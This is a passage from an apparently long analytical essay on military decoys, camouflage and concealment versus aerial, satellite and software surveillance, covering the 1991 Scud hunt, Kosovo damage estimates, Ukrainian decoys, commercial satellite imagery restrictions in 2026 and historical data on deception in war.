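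A radio decoy imitates the transmissions of a radar or a headquarters. One transmitter is cheap, but a false headquarters also needs messages that make sense together. The Soviet staff left a script behind in 1944 for this reason.

### The hunt for Iraq's missile launchers

Iraq fired nearly 90 modified Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, during the 1991 Gulf War, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American planners hoped to stop the attacks by bombing the fixed launch sites in western Iraq on the first night. But the fixed sites in effect served as decoys, because Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, many of which had left their bases by the end of August 1990.

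The launcher crews shortened their preparations, stayed off the radio and placed dummies around the launch areas. UN observers who later oversaw the destruction of the dummies reported that the best ones were indistinguishable by eye from real launchers at more than about 23 metres.

More than 80 percent of the Scud launches were at night. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches but located a target well enough to attack in only eight cases, according to the US Air Force's official survey, quoted in PBS Frontline's *weapons*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* estimates that a launcher could drive about eight kilometres in ten minutes, which left 200 square kilometres to search.

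Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers. Iraq probably started the war with fewer than 40, and at least 19 survived, so most of the claims must have been wrong. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any. The US Department of Defense accepts that most, and possibly all, of the roughly 100 launchers reported hit were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers on sensors. The estimates allow for a few real losses, but nobody has confirmed one.

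Real launchers were also hard to identify. Late in 1990, the Air Force tested its crews at night against a real Scud launcher, and they found it almost impossible to spot even with its exact coordinates. During the war, aircrews could not distinguish a launcher from a tanker truck on infrared and radar. At a press conference on 30 January 1991, the American command showed a video of what it said were launchers being hit, but they were probably fuel trucks. Tanker trucks misled American analysts in Iraq again in 2002.

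The hunt may still have hampered the Iraqis. They fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that, although the rate rose somewhat towards the end.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The weather was good on only 21 of those days, and pilots generally stayed high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes Serb dummy artillery pieces made of logs on old lorry wheels, and a plastic-sheeting bridge that pilots "destroyed" many times. A Yugoslav official told The Independent, in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, that missile crews fired and then put mock-ups where their batteries had been, so the mock-ups stood where NATO had detected real launches.

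Estimates of the damage differ enormously. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, gives the main ones and the equipment totals that Yugoslavia declared before and after the war under a regional arms agreement.

| Source | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
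| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared totals, 1999 to 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

The first three rows count self-propelled guns as tanks. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) explains how NATO got its figure of 93 from 181 strikes that pilots had reported. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits because at least one other source, such as cockpit video, supported the pilot. They classed 19 reports as duplicates and nine as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

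The dispute is mainly over the 67 hits without wrecks. NATO said the Serbs had removed the damaged vehicles, and cited tracks where they had dragged tanks away. But according to *Disjointed War*, the team that searched the sites found no drag marks. The Yugoslav army also had few heavy transporters and little reason to expose them to air attack to recover wrecks.

Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions over Kosovo, offers some evidence for NATO's explanation in *Attacking Fielded Forces*. He went back in 2010 to visit six of the sites. At one, a former Kosovo Albanian fighter said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away damaged vehicles. Haun also found that, of everything he had attacked, the Serbs had abandoned only what he hit in the last days of the war.

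The low figures are also open to doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* points out that Newsweek relied on a working draft by one part of the survey team. Yugoslavia may have falsified its declarations, and a tank that had been hit and repaired would still appear in them. Reports of the Serb commander's claim also differ, with Haun giving it as 13 tanks and The Independent as seven tanks and 13 anti-tank guns. The 26 wrecks are the firmest evidence, and the number of tanks destroyed was probably much closer to 26 than to 93.

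NATO dropped 956 munitions on supposed tanks, only 40 of them precision-guided, according to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about 37 munitions for each wreck. Confirmed decoys account for only 5 percent of the reported strikes, so misses and mistaken identity mattered more than decoys, unless many of the 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys.

Haun objects that the number of tanks destroyed is a poor measure of success, because a tank kept hidden to avoid attack can do little. This did not help civilians in Kosovo, because Serb soldiers kept expelling them using confiscated cars. He recalls that NATO's tactics rarely worked for more than a few days before the Serbs adjusted. He attacked a moving vehicle only once, on 8 April, because the Serbs then began moving at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles.

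### Wooden launchers and unarmed drones in Ukraine

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the decoys and sent back their positions. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had good reason to publicize the decoys' success.

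Published prices for such equipment vary widely, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a dummy costs $10,000, a cruise missile $1 million and a real launcher $5 million. A dummy pays for itself if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a missile. If five dummies stand near one real launcher and the attacker hits one of the six at random, the launcher has a five in six chance of surviving. Hitting all six would cost $6 million, more than the launcher is worth. But if the attacker can use $1,000 drones, it can hit all six for $6,000, and the dummies do little more than delay the launcher's loss.

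Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields, an even cheaper kind of decoy. These may fool someone looking at a single low-resolution image, but images taken over time can show that the painted aircraft never move.

Both sides have also flown decoys. In May 2023, fragments of an American MALD, a small missile that imitates an aircraft on radar, turned up in Russian-occupied Luhansk. Since 2024 Russia has mixed cheap drones called Gerbera and Parodiya with its Shahed attack drones, and the Ukrainian military showed captured examples of all three in Kyiv in June 2026, according to Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (2026). Many of the cheap drones carry no warhead, and some have a reflector that makes them look bigger on radar. If half the drones in a salvo are unarmed, a defender that shoots at all of them uses two interceptors for each armed drone it stops.

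Learning to recognise a Gerbera and letting it pass has become riskier. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, a new version called the Gerbera-2 carries a 25-kilogram warhead up to 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). If these are cheap enough, Ukraine can afford to shoot at decoys, although each decoy still takes up a crew's time.

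### What image recognition software can miss

Software can now search far more imagery than people can. Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that sensors produce more images in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year. She considers the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it slowly, but warns that software trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date as opponents modify their equipment and practise deception.

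In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres across the wings of real bombers. A person would still recognise the planes, but Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained in 2024 that the tyres make this hard for image recognition software.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues measured how much camouflage affects such software. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which are also designed to defeat sensors other than ordinary cameras. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the software finds each vehicle, draws a box closely around it and classifies it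 correctly.

Camouflage cut the score from 86.6 to 56.8. Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered a little under half the loss. Covering parts of the vehicles in the training pictures with plain black bars raised it to 62.6, so some of the gain came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles.

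This could help an observer prepare for camouflage it has never photographed, but only if the image editor can depict that camouflage accurately. The editor drew leaves and nets well. Multispectral covers are rare in ordinary photographs, and training on the editor's images of them lowered the score for that type from 75.4 to 70.9. When the researchers adapted the editor using 14 pairs of images made from real examples, the score rose to 76.5. A new kind of camouflage would presumably present the same problem until someone had pictures of it.

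The vehicles in this test were mostly close to the camera and easy to see, so the software's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested a different task, finding people and vehicles without naming their type. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The best family only approached an average precision of 30 percent, and all eight did poorly on small objects seen from above. None had been trained on military footage, so an army's own software should do better.

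### Do more sensors expose a decoy?

A decoy that works against one sensor often fails against another. A wooden launcher gives off no engine heat, and a corner reflector looks like scrap metal in a photograph. Real equipment also moves, warms up and needs fuel, so an observer who watches long enough should see the difference.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes a test of this idea with disguised uncrewed boats. A printed patch on the hull made one camera detector miss 6 of 33 boats and another miss 8 of 35, but neither detector labeled a boat as a harmless vessel. The patch did not hide the boat from radar, so a system that compares radar and camera detections would flag a radar track with no matching boat on camera. The researchers assumed this cross-check would work and did not test it at sea. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*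 (2026) provides the kind of images such systems need, with 3,726 matched sets from three kinds of sensor that include both metal and plastic tanks.

Haun's experience supports the case for watching targets continuously. His successful strike in April followed a live description from a Predator, a drone that could circle over a target for hours. In May he attacked a barn because heavy vehicle tracks led to it from freshly dug earthworks. When he went back, witnesses confirmed his reports wherever he had seen the target himself, but not at the one site where he had inferred its presence.

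More sensors do not always help, because they may all fail to make the same distinction. According to Millington, American radar aircraft over Kosovo could tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones but not military tractors and trailers from civilian ones. An analyst who dismisses everything that never moves will also dismiss some real equipment, because a tank that has stood under a net for a week with its engine off is as cold and still as a dummy.

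The deceiver can add signs of activity to a dummy, as Malinovsky did in 1944 with real men and anti-aircraft guns. Each addition requires money and people, so a decoy that must withstand months of observation by several sensors may no longer be cheap. Most decoys in these wars had a much easier task. An Iraqi dummy had to deceive a pilot for a few minutes at night, and a Gerbera only has to look dangerous until someone fires at it.

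## Commercial satellites and open-source analysts, 1999 to 2026

For most of the twentieth century, anyone hiding something from overhead view had to fool only enemy pilots and the few governments that owned reconnaissance satellites. Now they also have to fool newspapers, universities and anyone else who can buy a satellite image. Ikonos, an American satellite launched in September 1999, was the first to offer the public images at one-metre resolution. People who analyse such images and other public material call themselves open-source analysts.

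### From one metre to a picture a day

Journalists had used civilian satellites before Ikonos. According to the political science site Good Authority, ABC News confirmed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with pictures from SPOT, a French satellite. But few such satellites existed, and most people found their pictures hard to use.

In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026), who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, recalls that in about 2010 the best images most researchers could afford had a resolution close to one metre. Researchers could see an aircraft on a runway but could not identify its type. Several companies now offer a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, at which a person appears as a smudge about two pixels wide.

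Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs nearly all the world's land every day, but most of its satellites have a resolution of only three to four metres. Korda writes that some fleets can now cover the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres, which looks overstated. A high-resolution satellite photographing a strip 10 kilometres wide at a ground speed of 7 kilometres a second, for ten minutes on each of 15 orbits a day, would cover 630,000 square kilometres daily. Covering the world's land, about 149 million square kilometres, every day would take more than 230 such satellites and cloudless skies. Planet is still trying to speed up the deployment of a new fleet for monitoring broad areas, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*.

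Optics also limit the sharpness of a picture. The finest detail a telescope can resolve on the ground is about 1.22hλ/D, where h is the altitude, λ the wavelength of the light and D the width of the mirror. In green light, a one-metre mirror can resolve about 34 centimetres from an altitude of 500 kilometres and 17 centimetres from 250. But air drag is much stronger at the lower altitude, and the satellite covers less ground at once.

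Private radar satellites have also reached a resolution of 25 centimetres. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes five that the Emirati company Space42 had in full operation by June 2026. Radar can reveal changes that do not show up in a photograph. The echo from a gravel road combines reflections from thousands of stones. If the stones stay in place, a second pass from the same position records the same pattern, but a few heavy trucks will shift them and change it. Analysts compare the patterns from the two passes, a method called coherent change detection. In Korda's example, a photograph showed only that a road led to a facility, while the radar comparison showed that something had disturbed the road between two dates.

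Thermal imaging is less developed. Each pixel in a thermal image from the American Landsat satellites is 100 metres wide, so a whole factory may fill only a few pixels. In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a satellite with a resolution of about 3.5 metres, enough to show which building on a site was warm, but the satellite failed after about six months.

### How long something can stay in the open

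Suppose that usable looks at a site arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that an exposure of t hours goes unseen is then exp(−rt). With two looks a day, r is 2/24, and a six-hour exposure has a chance of exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent, of going unseen. With twelve looks a day, the chance drops to exp(−3), or about 5 percent.

If cloud spoils half of the twelve looks, the chance of escape rises to 22 percent. Repeated exposure lowers the chance. Someone who needs five separate six-hour exposures has about an 8 percent chance of escaping notice throughout, even if satellites get only two looks a day.

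The formula assumes that satellites pass without warning, so a hider who can predict the passes does much better than it implies. Planet publishes its satellites' orbits, and Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found 97 satellites listed that September. Amateurs track many other satellites, as they did when Allen Thomson worked out the gaps in coverage over Pokhran.

If the twelve looks come exactly two hours apart, a crew that knows the times can work between them. If it needs 20 minutes to remove its covers after each pass and 20 minutes to replace them before the next, it has 80 minutes to work in each gap. A six-hour job then needs five gaps and takes about ten hours, but no satellite sees it. If the looks came at random times, the same job would have a 5 percent chance of going unseen. The crew's method fails only when the gaps shrink to 40 minutes, or 36 looks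 a day, because it would then spend all its time handling covers.

Real passes are also less evenly spaced than this. Many camera satellites pass over in mid-morning, when the light is good, so a site may be photographed twice within an hour and not again that day. Radar satellites can image a site during some of the night.

A hider who knows a satellite's orbit can tell where it is, but still can't tell where it is pointing. By 2021, according to Good Authority, companies had launched or planned more than 700 imaging satellites. A crew that stopped work whenever one passed overhead might hardly work at all, even though most would be photographing something else. If the crew works through some of the passes, it again risks being photographed, and the formula applies with r as the rate at which customers order pictures of the site.

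Commercial imagery also helps hiders check their own work. Soviet planners needed their own satellites for this, but any government can now buy a picture of its own site and see what an analyst would see.

### The domes in the Chinese desert

Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague, came across a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. By matching features in it to commercial satellite pictures, he located a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres that outside researchers had not identified. Crews there were building new types of silo under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

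In the summer of 2021, researchers looked for the same domes elsewhere and found three fields in northern China with room for 320 silos. Decker Eveleth found the first, near Yumen, in June. Korda found the second, near Hami, in July, and the third emerged in August. China previously had only about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles. Korda notes that the new total was more than double the number Russia had in operation.

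The domes kept sand and sun off the work. They also hid the holes underneath, so analysts could not measure the silos or follow each stage of construction. Those details might have helped them judge which missile the silos were for. But the domes made the fields easy to recognise, because little else in a desert looks like dozens of identical domes about three kilometres apart. Each was large enough to stand out even in Planet's coarse daily pictures. Unlike the netting over single shafts at Pokhran, the domes gave researchers a pattern to look for across a whole region.

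It isn't clear that China was trying to hide the fields. Korda thinks the domes were partly meant to thwart imagery analysts, but a builder determined to conceal 320 silos would hardly have covered them all the same way and laid them out in a grid. Good Authority reports speculation that China wanted the fields to be seen. The nuclear analyst James Acton suggested a "shell game", in which a country builds more silos than it has missiles so that an attacker must aim at all of them. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. Korda treats the discovery as a sign of an "exponential increase" in the arsenal, but the pictures showed only how many missiles the fields could hold, not how many China had.

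US Strategic Command soon all but confirmed the finds. It had probably known about the silos for some time, but the researchers' pictures let it discuss them without revealing what its own satellites could do. Frank Wisner had no such pictures from outside researchers when he confronted Indian officials in 1995.

### What the companies withheld in 2026

American law lets the government restrict, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, American companies that sell high-resolution imagery (Arab News, *Planet Labs*). It has often used other means. For example, it bought up Ikonos's pictures of Afghanistan during the 2001 invasion (Kruczek 2026, *When Washington Closes the Shutter*). For years American companies could not sell pictures of Israel at resolutions finer than two metres, a limit since eased to 40 centimetres.

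The restrictions of 2026 began soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In early March Planet began delaying the release of some Middle East images by four days. On 9 March it extended the delay to 14 days, according to Aaj News' *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (2026). Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* adds that the area grew to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other large American supplier, was also limiting access. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions.

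On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of the conflict region taken from 9 March onward. It said the US government had asked all suppliers to do this, and its email, quoted by The Free Press Journal, described the step as voluntary. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The Washington Post later reported that both companies had complied with government requests, in an investigation that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). The public accounts do not establish what Vantor was asked, but the government is both companies' biggest customer, so a request would have been hard to refuse.

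In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also dates the change to early July.

The November and December reports of new limits are misleading. They derive from *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), an opinion video that The New York Times published on 11 November. Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite pictures to monitor wars, described a blackout that had lasted "for much of this year". Militarnyi repeated this on 29 November in *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), as did NEWSru.co.il on 2 December. Neither describes a restriction that began in the autumn, and Militarnyi says that Planet had partly restored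 access by then. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), an account of the video, even includes a Planet picture of an airport in Saudi Arabia taken on 18 September.

The one new development the video reported was that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government.

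### Whom the restrictions affected

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to attack American and allied forces. A delay of a few days could serve that purpose, because a ship or a missile battery will probably have moved by the time its picture is released. Longer delays could also be justified, because an attacker can use a picture of a damaged hangar to decide whether to strike it again.

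But Iran seems to have had non-American suppliers. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, there is no evidence that Iranian forces used pictures from any American company. JBizNews' *Iran hit US bases harder than Washington first revealed, satellite imagery shows* relays a Financial Times report that Iran had secretly acquired a Chinese-built spy satellite. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing.

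The restrictions hampered journalists. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how reporters used satellite pictures and videos to conclude that an American missile was probably responsible. A US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said that without recent pictures his team would have to qualify its findings until it could confirm them visually.

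### Counting damage with the enemy's photographs

Iranian state-affiliated media regularly published high-resolution satellite pictures that they said showed damage to American bases. Washington Post reporters collected 128 of them and checked that each showed the place named in its caption, then compared them with images from Sentinel-2, a European civil satellite system, and with Planet's pictures where they could get them. They verified 109 and left out 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign of manipulation.

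Sentinel-2's sharpest images have pixels ten metres wide, so a hangar 60 metres by 40 covers only about 24 of them. This resolution is too coarse to identify a damaged radar, but it may show that a roof changed colour between two dates. Sentinel-2 also records infrared light, in which burnt ground can stand out. The Iranian pictures supplied the detail, and Sentinel-2 provided an independent check that something had happened there.

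The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The reporters called it a partial count. Where they had no high-resolution picture of their own, they counted one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several hits. In Planet's pictures they also found ten damaged structures that Iranian media had not shown.

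The count is good evidence of damage but poor evidence of Iranian accuracy. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures for the Post, said they showed "no random craters indicating misses", but Iranian media chose which pictures to publish and had little reason to include misses. Cancian also noted that American forces may have let some missiles through to save interceptors, or made emptied parts of bases look occupied. If so, some of the 228 items were minor losses for the United States.

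One of the most valuable losses was an E-3 Sentry radar and command aircraft in Saudi Arabia. Its crews had repeatedly parked it in the same spot on an unprotected taxiway, which made it easier to hit. At Pokhran, by contrast, fixed parking places had helped the bulldozer crews avoid notice.

### Chinese companies watching American forces

As the Iran war began, detailed maps of American bases and aircraft carriers spread on social media. Many came from MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021. The Daily Herald's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that the company combines satellite pictures with the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, and uses AI to identify and count equipment. Before the attack on Iran, MizarVision published the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

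The sources of MizarVision's pictures are unclear. Some appear to come from Vantor and the European company Airbus, and an American researcher believes MizarVision buys many from Jilin, a Chinese satellite fleet. Vantor says it doesn't sell to Chinese entities. Planet says MizarVision is not a customer and that it found none of its own images when it checked MizarVision's wartime pictures.

Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an, claimed to have recorded two American stealth bombers talking to each other, and later deleted the recording. American officials doubt that Chinese companies can intercept such communications, and both companies have a reason to exaggerate because they are selling a product. Analysts note that the American operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, apparently surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the build-up months in advance. MizarVision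 may well have seen the ships, but that would not rule out surprise, since Israeli analysts also saw Egypt's troops before the 1973 attack and were still surprised by it.

### Fabricated pictures

The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times published "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar that it said Iran had destroyed. According to Ynet, which drew on a report in Wired, the "after" picture was a year-old photograph of Bahrain edited with Google's AI model Gemini. Independent analysts compared it with older satellite pictures and noticed the same objects in exactly the same positions. Iranians also edited real commercial pictures to remove damage from air bases and from oil refineries near Abadan.

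Faked satellite images are easy to make, but anyone with access to another satellite's archive can check them. The forger cannot alter the European Sentinel-2 images, and an old photograph passed off as new still shows the shadows and parked cars from the day it was taken. Claims of small damage are harder to check, because Sentinel-2 would not show the damage even if it were real. Withholding sharp American images therefore made forgery easier to get away with.

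Companies could attach a digital signature to each picture on board the satellite, which would make any later change to the file easier to detect. At present each company that handles a picture on its way to the customer largely has to trust the one before it.

A signature would not help if the scene itself was staged. Ynet reports that Israel and the United States set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at their bases and moved armoured vehicles around before the attack on Iran, so that Iranian analysts would see only routine training or defensive preparations.

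### Is hiding coming to an end?

Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force officer, told the Post that the battlefield has become "translucent and increasingly transparent". He is largely right about large installations that cannot move. China could not have kept 320 silos secret for long with daily satellite pictures on sale, and the United States could not hide the damage to its bases. Researchers can now use the same kinds of pictures to survey AI data centers, but the pictures cannot show what is inside the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain.

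Even large sites can go unnoticed if nobody is looking for them. Construction at Yumen seems to have begun around March 2020, more than a year before Eveleth found the field, and Planet photographed the area daily throughout. The evidence was in those pictures, but someone had to know where to search and what the domes meant. Korda writes that analysts can take years to learn this and that imagery is often too expensive for individual researchers. Sharper pictures are also much scarcer, since somebody usually has to order them.

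Outside analysts can be very accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague estimated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads, just before the government announced that it had 5,113. But they relied heavily on budget papers, treaty data and other documents, and China publishes far less of this material, so we can't infer from their success how accurate an estimate of China's arsenal will be.

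Mistakes also spread as stories pass from one outlet to another. Israel National News, citing a BBC report, wrote that Planet's restored images showed destruction at nearly 800 military sites. Ukrinform, summarizing the same report, wrote that Planet had restored access to images of 800 places in Iran. Ukrinform's version is more likely to be correct, because the BBC had closely examined only two areas, Isfahan and Bushehr.

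In spring 2026, two suppliers changed their rules and outsiders lost access to most high-resolution images of a major war, which showed how much open-source analysis depends on a few companies. Some governments have responded by buying satellites, but Kelevitch argues that this only moves the dependence elsewhere. The Emirati radar satellites were built with Iceye, a Finnish company, and Finland is subject to European export controls. By 13 July, those controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. Sentinel-2 remained available, but its ten-metre resolution is too coarse to count aircraft reliably.

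Open-source analysts also have to publish their methods if they want others to check their findings, so the people they watch can study those methods. After 2021 any Chinese engineer could learn that the domes had exposed the fields, and could vary the covers and the spacing at the next site. Some methods are harder to evade even when everyone knows them. A builder could defeat coherent change detection by paving the road, since trucks leave no tracks on asphalt, but a new paved road to a remote site would be easy to see in an ordinary photograph.

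## How quickly watched actors learn what gives them away

To measure an adaptation lag, we need to know when the watched side learned of an indicator and when its countermeasure began to work. Often only the watched side knows either date. For example, nobody outside China knows whether engineers there have changed their covers since 2021, when inflatable domes revealed the missile fields. The table lists cases where both dates are known at least roughly.

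| What gave the activity away | How the watched side learned | Countermeasure | Adaptation lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serb vehicles moving by day in Kosovo | A NATO air strike, April 1999 | Moving at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles | Days | Medium: one pilot's account |
| Iranian officials' phones | Israeli strikes, June 2025 | A ban on devices connected to public networks | Days | High for the order, low for how many people obeyed it |
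| Soviet weapons in the open under the KH-11 | Kampiles sold the manual, early 1978 | Moving some weapons out of view | Under nine months | Medium: there may have been other causes |
| Unencrypted links between Yahoo's data centers | Press stories from June 2013 | Encryption | Under ten months | High |
| Messages on a Soviet naval cable | Pelton, January 1980 | Removing the tap | Under two years | Fairly high |
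| Trucks, cables and digging at Pokhran | An American photograph, December 1995 | Night work, nets, buried cables, fixed parking | At most 29 months | High that engineers learned from it, low for the length |
| Soviet missile telemetry | Documents sold from 1975, and arms talks | Encryption | Up to about four years | Low |
| Soviet equipment in the open during satellite passes | Tracking of orbits from 1960 | Pass warnings, covers, radar silence | Up to six years for written procedures, about ten for a national system | Medium |
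| An Iraqi reactor that aircraft could find and bomb | The Israeli raid of June 1981 | Uranium enrichment in plain buildings | Eight and a half years | High for the dates, medium for the motive |
| Iranian halls dug from the surface at Natanz | Public exposure, August 2002 | Tunnels at Fordow | Still not secret after seven years | Low: digging may have begun earlier |

As with responses to leaks, the lag depends mostly on what the countermeasure requires. Silence and careful timing take hours or days. Covers, decoys and new procedures take weeks or months, because crews have to make them and practise using them. Even in wartime, the Soviet General Staff allowed about a month between ordering the false troop concentrations of 1944 and starting the display. Digging a plant into a mountain or switching to another technology takes years.

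Watched actors probably learn much faster than most of these figures suggest. Clark writes that the American protest gave India an "excellent understanding" of what imagery analysts looked for, and most of the 29 months that followed were spent waiting for political permission. A watcher that has revealed an indicator should therefore assume that the other side understood it almost at once, and estimate how long the easiest countermeasure would take.

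### The missing cases

The table leaves out countermeasures that no watcher ever noticed, because outsiders learn about concealment from the inspection reports, trials and memoirs that follow its failure. Iraq is in the table only because it lost a war and had to admit inspectors. If it had not invaded Kuwait, the same eight years of work might have produced a bomb, and the dates might never have been published.

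Some actors also learn of an indicator and do nothing about it, out of carelessness or because the remedy costs too much. An agency that still benefits from such an indicator has no reason to disclose it. Hiders look slower and clumsier than they are because their successes are missing from the record, but they also look quicker because their failures to respond are missing. There is no way to tell which effect is larger, so an average lag would mean very little.

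### Counting deceptions in war

Military history offers a larger sample. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. They include 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception, 47 tactical cases, and 53 battles with neither. One strategic case came too late for most of the tables. In the other 67, the initiating side used deception 56 times and achieved surprise in 49 of those, or 88 percent. The tactical rate was almost the same, at 25 out of 28. Heuer quotes a slightly higher figure from this research, 91 percent, and adds that 79 percent of the cases exploited something the victim already believed.

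Deception also seems to have helped attackers considerably. When they combined it with surprise, the enemy lost an average of 6.3 men for each attacker lost, compared with 2.0 when they achieved surprise without deception. These averages exclude roughly the most extreme tenth of cases. A commander with the time and staff to plan a deception may also have been better prepared in other ways.

The success rate is less impressive given how Whaley found the cases. Only six came to his attention already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. This search was much less likely to turn up deceptions that fooled nobody. If he found only a third of the strategic failures, there were 21 rather than seven, and the success rate falls to 70 percent (49 out of 70).

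The figures also can't show how much deception improves the odds. Whaley listed a strategic battle only if it involved surprise or deception, and he picked the 53 battles with neither as a contrast, not at random, so nobody can calculate from the figures how often attackers achieved surprise without attempting deception. He was open about this, avoided statistical tests and warned readers against applying his percentages to other periods.

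The 79 percent figure shows that deceivers usually build on an existing belief, but not that they fail when they don't. Suppose both of the percentages that Heuer quotes refer to the same cases. Even if every failure was among the 21 percent of cases that did not exploit a belief, 57 percent of those cases (12 of the 21 percentage points) still succeeded. The case for reinforcing a belief rests more on the psychology than on this count.

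Two other results concern the watcher more than the hider. Whaley attributes no more than four of 61 strategic surprises mainly to tight security. Some warning nearly always got out, and the victim misread it. Heuer also reports ten cases from this research in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. They judged only one set in ten correctly, and tossing a coin for each set would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Ten cases that historians found worth recording are not a fair sample, but they suggest that a hider can fail to conceal some indicators and still succeed if the watcher explains them away.

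### Why the watcher is slow to notice

After a countermeasure starts to work, the watcher keeps trusting the old indicator until someone realises it has stopped meaning anything. The American analysts watching Pokhran never realised this. Heuer describes experiments that help explain this second delay.

In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some of them that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, then later admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance. The participants still believed that they were good or bad at the task, as they had been told, and so did people who had only watched them. Heuer tentatively suggests that people invent reasons for what they have been told, and that these reasons still seem plausible after the evidence has been discredited. An agency that learns that one of its sources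 was false may likewise keep believing what the source led it to believe.

Another experiment used diagrams of the ways a complex system could fail. When the experimenters left out whole branches, even specialists failed to allow for what was missing. An indicator that a hider has suppressed is a similar gap, since the analyst sees nothing that points to it. Collecting more information may make the problem worse. Heuer reports that extra information generally made analysts more confident but no more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already had.

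Telling analysts to be more suspicious does not reliably help either. Whaley found that deceivers succeeded almost regardless of their victims' own skill at deception. Heuer argues that analysts who start to doubt all their evidence fall back on their preconceptions and reject whatever contradicts them, which may be the true part. In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack on Israel, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's genuine offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for another attack.

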